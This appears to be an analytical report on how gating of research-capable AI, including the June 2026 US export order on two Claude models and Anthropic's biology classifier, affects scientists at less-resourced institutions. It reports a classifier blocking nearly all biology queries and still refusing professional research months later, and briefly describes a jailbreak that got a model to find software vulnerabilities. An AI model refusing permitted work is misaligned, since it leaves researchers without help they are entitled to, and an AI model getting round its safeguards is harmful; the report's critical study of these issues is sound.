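# How restricting access to research-capable AI affects scientists in less-resourced institutions and countries

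## What gating is and how it could concentrate research

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, design molecules and prove theorems. The companies that build the strongest systems restrict some of these abilities, and governments have added limits of their own, because an ability that helps a researcher can also help someone make a weapon. Gating means limiting who may use an AI system's research abilities, or for what, to prevent misuse. A high price is therefore not a gate, although it can exclude the same people. Critics fear that gating will shift AI-assisted research towards wealthy, well-connected institutions and favoured countries, at the expense of less-resourced institutions. These are institutions short of money, computing power, staff or recognition, whether in poor countries or rich ones.

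Access matters to working scientists because the models now do specialist work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models successfully designed protein binders for 14 of 15 targets. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target, and they often mark the start of a drug project. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months for each target. Between 22 and 35 percent of the individual designs bound, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical of protein design today. In physics, OpenAI's *Science* page announced in November 2026 that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had helped turn a proposal for defining the Standard Model (the theory of the known particles and most of their forces) on a grid of points into a detailed proof.

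### Four forms of gate

A gate by subject leaves the model open to the public but restricts certain topics, typically in biology, chemistry or computer security. The company runs a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests about those topics. When the classifier flags a request, the model may refuse it, or the company may send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. The classifier can also flag a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Much of the science of infectious disease is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm, so a virologist can expect more false positives than a historian.

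Gating by vetted user limits access to people whose identity, institution and purpose have been checked. A trusted access programme gives these users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, sketch a strict version for AI systems that carry out sensitive research largely on their own. Scientists would use such systems only through monitored cloud services. Only "trusted academic or government institutions" would get access, after identity checks and under detailed audits, and a sign of dangerous intent would end it immediately.

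Gating by country or nationality restricts access according to where users are or which passport they hold, regardless of their individual record or purpose. A government can order it, or a company can impose it on its own initiative. Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind think that security worries could, in the extreme, split science into national silos, with states treating discoveries as strategic assets.

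Finally, the maker can keep the model for its own staff and a few partners. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, asks whether AI has opened a golden age of research only "for some", and points to a mathematician who works inside an AI company with its most advanced models and tools. A milder restriction is to offer the model as an online service but withhold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The choice matters a good deal for biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms, because a scientist who has downloaded one can keep using it without anyone's permission.

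These forms of gating affect different people. On paper, a subject gate applies equally to everyone in a field. A nationality gate can exclude a rich university in a restricted country, or a single foreign postdoc in a laboratory that otherwise has access. An institution's standing matters most directly in vetting. Keeping a model unreleased excludes nearly everyone, including well-funded researchers.

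The security case for gates is serious. Making a pathogen or a chemical weapon used to take years of training and hands-on skill, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI systems linked to automated laboratories could let untrusted people skip much of that. They also argue that dangerous knowledge may be impossible to take back once it spreads. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that general-purpose models can supply laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to biological and chemical weapons, although nobody knows how much this raises the real-world risk.

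### The concentration claim

King, who helped build the first robots to choose and run their own experiments, warns of "a new scientific aristocracy": a few states, companies and universities in control of the systems that make the most important discoveries. He thinks the same systems could equally give a researcher at a small university the help of a large interdisciplinary team, and that policy will decide between the two. Tomašev and colleagues favour restricted access for dangerous abilities, yet they accept the critics' point that restricting access concentrates power. For gates in particular, the claim rests on three premises:

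1. The model speeds up research.
2. The gate admits well-placed scientists more often than others.
3. Those whom it refuses have no equal substitute.

Gating can concentrate research only if all three conditions hold. Restricting a useless model harms nobody. If a gate excludes rich and poor institutions at the same rate, their relative positions stay the same. If an equally good tool is available without restrictions, the gate is little more than a nuisance.

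There is good evidence that AI helps scientists produce more work, but less evidence about how it affects originality. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints that found output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. Non-native English speakers were among those who gained most. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week and spending most of it on more research. The scientists also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking the AI's output. Where experiments limit progress, a laboratory without equipment gets less out of the model than one with it, whether or not access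 to the model is restricted.

Castellacci and colleagues find no comparable rise in novelty or breakthroughs. But the studies they cite for this were published between 2011 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about models that design working proteins.

The form of a gate determines how much of the speed-up it removes. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. A gate on hazardous biology leaves most of this use available to most researchers, whereas a ban on a whole country removes all of it for researchers there.

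Whether vetting favours well-resourced applicants is harder to assess from first principles. It need not, but the worry is that reviewers will rely on what they can check: a university they recognise, a biosafety committee, an official email address, and an administrator with time to fill in forms and answer audits. An independent researcher or small college with an innocent purpose may have none of these. Castellacci and colleagues argue more generally that rules for AI in research put the heaviest compliance burden where capacity is weakest, unless someone designs them otherwise. This is a reason to expect uneven admission but not a measurement of it, and the answer may well differ between programmes.

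A scientist who is refused access can usually turn to a fallback model, an older model, an open-weight model, or a colleague elsewhere who has access and will run the query, but who may then want a say in the project. The effect of the refusal depends on how much worse the substitute is. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at less-resourced universities and in the Global South often rely on older models or restricted free versions. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised scientific models alongside general language models, for largely different tasks, so the specialised models are not an adequate substitute either.

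Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that the median model scientists adopted in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median model developers built that year, compared with 1.8 times smaller in 2019. Researchers who use larger models also publish in higher-impact journals. Weaker tools may hold researchers back, but stronger groups could simply be quicker to adopt large models. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) raises the same possibility about its own finding that AI and supercomputing are associated with frontier discoveries. Most scientists in 2024 used models far from the frontier, and gating can explain little of a gap that wide.

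### Three outcomes that people confuse

"Concentration" can refer to at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One form of concentration is a wider gap between research groups. If well-placed laboratories double their output and the rest produce a third more, the gap grows even though all have gained. Whether that is bad depends on what one cares about. A patient waiting for a treatment may welcome the extra research whoever does it, while a young scientist competing for a post has reason to object.

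Another is an absolute loss, where the excluded end up with less than they had before. This requires a further mechanism, such as losing access to a tool that a laboratory has already built into its work. Competition can also cause it, because the number of journals, grants and jobs does not grow with the number of papers. A laboratory that writes as many papers as before could therefore publish fewer of them. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI increases the number of submissions. In it, early adopters gain at first, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior academics at less prestigious institutions suffer most.

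The remaining outcome is a change in which questions scientists study. A review by Castellacci and colleagues relies on a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics studied, as work moved towards areas rich in data. These are effects of AI use in general, with or without gates. A subject gate can also shift research by slowing a virologist's project while leaving a neighbouring, unrestricted topic easy to study. This can happen equally in rich and poor laboratories, changing the questions they study without changing the gap between them. Where a gate favours well-placed researchers, their interests determine how the strongest tools are used, and a disease that matters only in a poor region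 may lose the people most likely to work on it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A rich laboratory produces 10 papers a year and a poor one produces 2, a ratio of 5. A new model doubles the output of any laboratory that can use it. The outputs below are averages over many laboratories of each kind.

| Situation | Rich laboratory | Poor laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
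| Before the model | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Equal access for all | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Gate admits 80% of rich and 30% of poor laboratories | 18 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Same gate, but a substitute gives the refused half the gain | 19 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| No gate, but only 30% of poor laboratories can afford the model | 20 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Gate and price together, independent of each other | 18 | 2.18 | 8.3 |

With equal access, the ratio of rich to poor laboratories' output stays at 5, although the difference in papers grows from 8 to 16. The gate raises the ratio to 6.9, even though no laboratory produces less than it did before the model arrived and the average poor laboratory produces 30 percent more. Compared with equal access, the gate reduces the rich laboratory's output by 10 percent and the poor laboratory's by 35 percent. A decent substitute brings the ratio most of the way back to 5.

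The gate raises the ratio less when many poor laboratories cannot pay for access. If only 30 percent of them can pay, the ratio is 7.7 without the gate and 8.3 with it, an increase of about 0.6, compared with 1.9 when money was no obstacle.

An example with 100 poor laboratories shows why. Thirty can pay for the model, but the gate refuses 21 of them, leaving 9 with access. Of the 70 that cannot pay, 21 would pass the gate and 49 would fail it. The binding constraint, meaning the barrier whose removal would give a laboratory access, is the gate for the 21 that can pay but fail vetting, and the price for the 21 that would pass but cannot pay. The other 49 gain access only if both barriers are removed. Removing either the gate or the price alone therefore raises the number with access from 9 to 30, and removing both raises it to 100.

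The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two barriers are independent. If the 30 poor laboratories that can pay are the same 30 that pass vetting, the gate takes no output from poor laboratories, while rich ones still lose a tenth of theirs. The ratio then falls from 7.7 to 6.9, so the gate narrows the gap. If the gate instead refused all 30 that can pay, the ratio would be 9. Laboratories with money tend to have recognition too, so vetting in practice probably falls somewhere between full overlap and independence, which would make its separate effect on poor laboratories smaller than the table suggests. A nationality gate differs because it can refuse exactly those laboratories in a barred country that had the money.

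Scientists also face barriers other than gating, including price. In *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter, early-career geoscientists warn that paid AI subscriptions separate institutions that can afford them from those that cannot. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers free places to up to 200,000 researchers. Such places remove the price but leave any gating in place. According to Castellacci and colleagues, much of the disagreement about AI and equality in science is about access. Optimists assume that access to AI is the binding constraint, while sceptics reply that older inequalities shape access itself.

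### What open-science norms allow

Scientists who object to gates often appeal to open science, the principle that research results and tools should be available to all. The main international statement of this principle is UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021). UNESCO says that 193 countries adopted it and that it was the first international standard-setting instrument on the subject. It calls for equal access to scientific knowledge regardless of factors such as location, nationality, income and career stage.

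Under the Recommendation, access should be "as open as possible", and any restrictions must be "proportionate and justified". UNESCO accepts only certain grounds for restricting access, including national security, public order, privacy, confidentiality, intellectual property, and the protection of secret indigenous knowledge and of endangered species. Where data or code cannot be open to all, specific users may still receive them under defined criteria, an arrangement close to trusted access. Local, national or regional governing bodies set those criteria, whereas an AI company running its own programme sets them itself.

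UNESCO's Recommendation lists national security as a reason for restricting access, so an AI gate against weapons research can qualify if it is proportionate. Inability to pay is not a listed reason, and UNESCO rejects paywalls for scientific publications, so by this standard a price can be harder to defend than a gate. Restricting access by nationality for security reasons invokes a listed exception, but it conflicts with UNESCO's position that access should not depend on nationality. The Recommendation asks states to act and does not bind companies. It covers publications, data, software and hardware, but not commercial models that companies run as a service.

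Proportionality carries over most easily. King proposes much the same test, which he calls "responsible openness", and would aim controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than at whole fields of science. A classifier that blocks requests for help making a pathogen more transmissible would pass this test, but it would need to be justified if it also stopped a hospital laboratory from analysing routine samples.

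## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, which lasted 18 days, was the government's first use of export controls, the laws on what may leave the country, to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it blocked Americans as well.

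### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with limits on biology and safety classifiers that blocked much computer-security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity programme.

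Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury Secretary to warn that users could jailbreak the models (get round their safeguards), according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On Friday 12 June officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), they wanted this done within 90 minutes and gave no details. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It disabled both models for every customer that night but kept older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, available.

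The government lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of organisations, but only for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

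| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide, with a stricter classifier | Approved US organisations, with other partners still to follow |

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The settlement therefore makes Fable 5 somewhat less useful to scientists who write software, wherever they work.

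Only the approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. By then nobody needed a licence, so the foreign partners were waiting for an informal agreement. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

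Cost soon became another barrier for laboratories with little money. Most paid plans included Fable 5 only until 7 July, and only for up to half of a user's weekly allowance. After that, subscribers had to buy usage credits to use the model.

### How the order worked

US export law covers technology as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. The bureau normally publishes a new control as a rule and invites comments. It can skip this with an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement takes effect at once. The bureau had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional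 committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any country or transferring them to a "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

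The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. When someone in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a supervisor in Boston who shows a controlled design to a Brazilian student has exported it to Brazil. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists an exemption for "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees.

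A similar rule applies abroad. If a German institute shares controlled US technology with an Indian employee, US law can treat that as a re-export to India. Lutnick's letter applied to these transfers too, so a licence for the institute might not have covered everyone who worked there.

These rules probably do not apply to an AI model offered as an online service, because a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can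 with effort reconstruct the source code from it. The same reasoning should cover a chatbot, even if, as Commerce might object, a foreign developer can copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote use under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

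To block only the users covered by the order, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship and immigration status. An email address or payment card shows neither, and a connection from within the United States could belong to a visiting foreign student. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one.

Many people also use Claude through other companies' software and have no direct dealings with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised those companies to find out which foreign employees, contractors and automated tools could reach the models. A university that had built Fable 5 into its own systems would have faced the same task. Because any failure carried penalties, Anthropic could comply that evening only by cutting off access for everyone.

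### Whom a selective ban would exclude

If Anthropic had been able to check which users were foreign nationals, the order would have excluded everyone outside the United States except Americans and US permanent residents living abroad. It would have applied to rich and poor countries alike, so a professor at Oxford and a lecturer in Malawi would both have lost access. The ban would therefore have widened the gap between American science and everyone else's, but not necessarily the gap between Oxford and Malawi.

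Inside the United States, the order would have excluded people on temporary visas. Official statistics divide people in almost the same way as the deemed-export rule, grouping permanent residents with citizens. The table gives the 2024 figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citizenship of graduate students and postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*.

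| Group | Total | Temporary visa holders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs | 69,877 | 40,746 | 58.3% |
| Doctoral students | 312,148 | 130,854 | 41.9% |
| Master's students | 505,930 | 183,715 | 36.3% |

Postdocs and doctoral students do much of the daily work of academic research, and 45 percent of the two groups combined would have lost access. The survey covers universities and their affiliates, so it excludes foreign scientists in company laboratories. More than half of the postdocs work in biomedical science or clinical medicine, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*. Those fields would probably have had the most people lose access.

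Under such a ban, the head of a laboratory and its American students could use the model, but most of its postdocs could not. An American colleague could run a query for them and pass on the answer, which is probably allowed if the law controls only the model. But Rozenshtein notes that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Giving such an answer to a foreign colleague would then also be a deemed export. The risk looks remote for an answer about protein folding, but a cautious university might forbid sharing answers anyway.

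Within the United States, the order could increase or reduce the concentration of research in rich institutions. A famous laboratory that recruits worldwide may depend on foreign postdocs far more than a small college whose staff are nearly all citizens, in which case the ban would harm the laboratory more. The published totals do not separate rich institutions from poor ones, so they do not show which group the ban affects more.

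Lutnick's exemption of 26 June instead based foreign nationals' access on their employer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the text, which freed the listed organisations and "their foreign national employees" from the licence requirement. A foreign engineer could use Mythos 5 again only if their company was on the list, which Lutnick reserved the right to change at any time.

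If the government applied this model to universities, foreign postdocs at the listed ones would be exempt, though students whom the university does not employ might not be. Foreign researchers' access would also depend on their institution's standing, because a list of about a hundred organisations could include well-known research universities but not most colleges. A nationality ban with such exemptions could therefore concentrate research at fewer US institutions, even if a plain nationality ban would not.

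### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks.

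David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official claimed to Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used the jailbreak to unlock the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. The privacy association IAPP cites a Politico report in which another official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. Kessler denied that the order was based on Jassy's phone call and said that the government had made its own assessment.

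Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It denied refusing to fix anything and said officials had approved Fable 5's release. It said the jailbreak was narrow and consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair the flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

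Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and they covered only one jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only safeguards separate the public product from what Anthropic describes as the most effective AI tool for finding and exploiting software flaws. The company expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of these abilities. A government could reasonably have worried about the next jailbreak rather than the one in Amazon's report.

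The order's breadth is much harder to justify. One of its two legal grounds was a regulation on military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian studying glaciers. Neither side suggested that scientific work was the danger. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same things, as Anthropic found, the order also kept little from China's intelligence services. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

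The settlement fits the proportionality test in UNESCO's Recommendation better than the order did. The new classifier restricts a particular ability for all users, regardless of nationality.

### Effects on research abroad

Nobody appears to have measured how the shutdown affected research groups, either abroad or in the United States. The documented complaints come from outside research. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber defences of US allies, and Semafor reported that European officials resented depending on decisions made in Washington. Another complaint came from Legion LegalTech, which sells legal software.

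The order probably did little direct harm to science. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few laboratories can have built it into their work. Its users went back to the models they had been using the week before. Losing a slightly better assistant for 18 days may have bothered a scientist with an urgent deadline, but it would not have determined the outcome of a two-year project.

A longer shutdown of the same kind would not have provided much more evidence about concentration, because everyone lost Fable 5 together. To measure the effect of a nationality restriction, one would compare foreign scientists who lost a model with similar Americans who kept it, and in June no American customers kept it. Mythos 5 did allow such a comparison after 26 June, when US organisations had it and foreign partners did not. But those organisations were using it to defend software and infrastructure,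 so the comparison would provide little evidence about laboratories.

Access to the newest US models is nonetheless less secure than it looked before June. A single letter, sent without notice late on a Friday, made a model unavailable worldwide within hours. A laboratory in Nairobi or Lyon that plans a long project around such a model now has a reason to keep an alternative ready, which means testing a second system and perhaps rewriting software for it. This is easier for groups with their own programmers.

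Under a lasting ban, companies would have time to build identity checks, which would restore access for Americans but not for foreigners. The gap could then grow with every new model. Foreign scientists would also have time to adapt by switching to other models or joining a collaborator in the United States, although moving there on a temporary visa would not help. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would drive Chinese-born AI researchers at US companies back to China, but eighteen days was too short a time to test this.

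### Access for approved partners

On 26 June, while the order was in force, OpenAI launched a competing model, GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners, which Semafor described as government-approved. OpenAI said it had shown the model to the government beforehand and was limiting the launch at the government's request. It called the arrangement a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI also told the government that reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

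No law required this delay, and it applied equally to American and foreign scientists outside the group. The partners had a head start of some weeks, which matters in research mainly when several groups are racing for the same result. But if governments began requesting such delays before every major release, the partners would always get access first, and it would matter a good deal whether universities were among them.

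At their summit in France in mid-June, G7 leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading US models, according to Stan (2026) in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, citing Reuters. In Lutnick's exemption a trusted partner was an organisation, but between governments the phrase could as easily mean a country. A tier of trusted countries would probably begin with the G7 members, which are all wealthy, and scientists in poor countries would then be shut out because their governments lacked the right alliances. That would lead to concentration more directly than the June order, which treated Britain and Malawi the same. However, the leaders were discussing an idea and had not set up a scheme with published criteria.

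Project Glasswing shows how the partners a company chooses can be spread across countries. Anthropic gave another 150 or so organisations in more than 15 countries access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. That is fairly wide for a cybersecurity programme, but the expansion cannot have included most of the world's countries. MLex does not name the countries, so their average income is unknown.

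A place in the programme does not guarantee access either. Semafor reported that US officials objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with partners they considered too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Even an organisation in a country allied with the US can evidently meet Anthropic's requirements and still face objections from US officials, because of business ties that have little to do with how it would use the model.

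Scientists outside Glasswing lose less than the secrecy around Mythos might suggest, because Glasswing is meant to find and repair software flaws, and Fable 5 offers the same underlying model for most research outside the restricted subjects. The exclusion matters most for academics who study computer security, and for universities and hospitals that must protect their networks with weaker tools.

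### Rules on foreign access after the order

Foreign scientists in late 2026 do not need a US licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick's notice of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew the licence requirement for both ordinary and deemed exports, so foreign students and postdocs in US laboratories do not need one either. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, lists the order as revoked. Anthropic separately decides which organisations can use Mythos 5.

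In July Kessler described the executive order of 2 June as the current framework for new models. The order asks agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. As Kessler described it, no part of the scheme depends on a user's nationality.

It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that Anthropic received the June order even though it had given the government a preview of its model and cooperated on the risks. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's path. He also expected the government to write more rules on releases. Legion LegalTech's legal question, whether using a model over the internet is an export at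 all, did not stop Commerce from issuing the June order, and the order's withdrawal left it unanswered.

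## Anthropic's limits on biology and its vetting of life scientists

When Claude Fable 5 became publicly available again in July 2026, foreign scientists could use it on the same terms as Americans, but biologists of every nationality could use it for very little of their work. Anthropic had restricted the model's help with biology since its launch, and it still reserves its models' full biological abilities for organisations it has vetted. At launch, Anthropic also limited the model's help with building AI systems, without telling users when that limit applied.

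### How the biology safeguard works

The safety classifier checks both users' requests and Fable 5's answers, and the system passes restricted biology to an Anthropic Opus model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the Opus model is less capable in biology, so it can give less help to someone planning an attack. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August.

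Anthropic trains the classifier to apply a "constitution", a written set of rules that describe which content to restrict and which to allow. Staff write the rules, produce training examples that follow them, train the classifier on the examples and then test what it blocks. To change what the classifier restricts, they have to repeat the whole process.

Anthropic sorts biological content into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to the line, and clearly harmless. The classifier blocks the first two bands and part of the third, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The margin is there because classifiers make mistakes and people disguise dangerous requests as ordinary ones. A wider margin stops more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives.

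A more accurate classifier will let through a student whose homework question falls in the margin, because Anthropic blocks such questions by mistake, or at least reluctantly. But Anthropic blocks dual-use virology on purpose, so a virologist who does this work will need either different rules or an exemption from them, however accurate the classifier becomes.

Anthropic gives two examples of why legitimate and dangerous requests are hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier cannot determine a user's purpose from just a request to purify the toxin.

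*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, a firm that advises life-science companies, quotes Anthropic's help pages on how fallbacks work. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so harmless questions after a flagged one can also go to the weaker model. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. The classifier also scans connected files, search results and stored memory, so an attached paper can trigger it even if the scientist's question would not.

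Laboratories that call the model from their own software must also handle refusals in their code. According to IntuitionLabs, a blocked request returns the same status code as a successful one, plus a field that marks it as a refusal, and developers must opt in to automatic retries on another model. A program that ignores the field could count refusals as results. With retries switched on, a single dataset can contain answers from two models of different ability. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model produced each answer. Groups without a software engineer may not know they need to do this, though an engineer can set it up in an afternoon.

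### The launch and the August update

Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had also promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash when people learned that questions about biological and chemical research went to an older model. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, discussed the refusals alongside Anthropic's own test results for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In those tests, general biologists using Mythos 5 matched specialists and completed in 16 hours an analysis that would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days.

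The launch classifier blocked many people who were not doing research but wanted to interpret a laboratory result, understand a symptom or learn biology for a course. IntuitionLabs cites Anthropic's figure that false positives occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes programmers, lawyers and others who never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists were blocked.

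The US order in June took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. Excluding the time the model was offline, the original block lasted about 40 days, until Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and had retrained the classifier on new examples.

In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Patients, students and teachers benefited most, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

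Both statements can be true. Suppose that 1,000 biology requests a week had triggered the old classifier, of which 900 were everyday questions and 100 were professional research. An 85 percent reduction would leave 150, which could include all 100 research requests, so researchers would have gained nothing. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, is consistent with this reading because it describes the same update and applies the 85 percent to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

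The effect also varied by product. IntuitionLabs reports that fallbacks of all kinds fell by about 67 percent on Anthropic's chat website, but by only 17 percent in Claude Code, its programming tool, and 7 percent on its developer platform. Many fallbacks in the last two products probably concern computer security, which the update did not change. Even so, a computational biologist using either of them would have noticed much less change than a student using the website.

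The update helped less-resourced institutions because many of them teach far more biology than they research. A small college can now use Fable for most of an undergraduate biology course. Fable is still blocked for the research that would raise the college's scientific standing, but the same block applies to Harvard unless it has been vetted.

### The argument for an early release with a broad block

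Anthropic says it could either release Fable 5 with a crude, very broad block or hold the model back until it had a better classifier, which would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. It chose the block and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate biologists, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The argument is sound for most users. A physicist or historian got the model early and lost nothing. A biologist with no other way to get access was no worse off, since they would have been using Opus over the summer whether or not Anthropic waited. The only difference for the biologist is that, if Anthropic had waited, nobody else outside the company would have had the model either.

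The argument is weaker over a longer period. Anthropic compared a temporary inconvenience for biologists with a delay of weeks or months for everybody. The inconvenience was temporary for students and patients, but professional biologists were still blocked in November, five months after the launch. For them, the relevant comparison is with a third option, opening a vetting programme to applications on the day the public model came out. HLTH (2026) reported at the launch that "selected biology researchers" could already use Mythos 5, alongside the cybersecurity partners in Project Glasswing. Biologists whom Anthropic had not selected therefore fell behind some of their direct competitors and had no programme to apply to.

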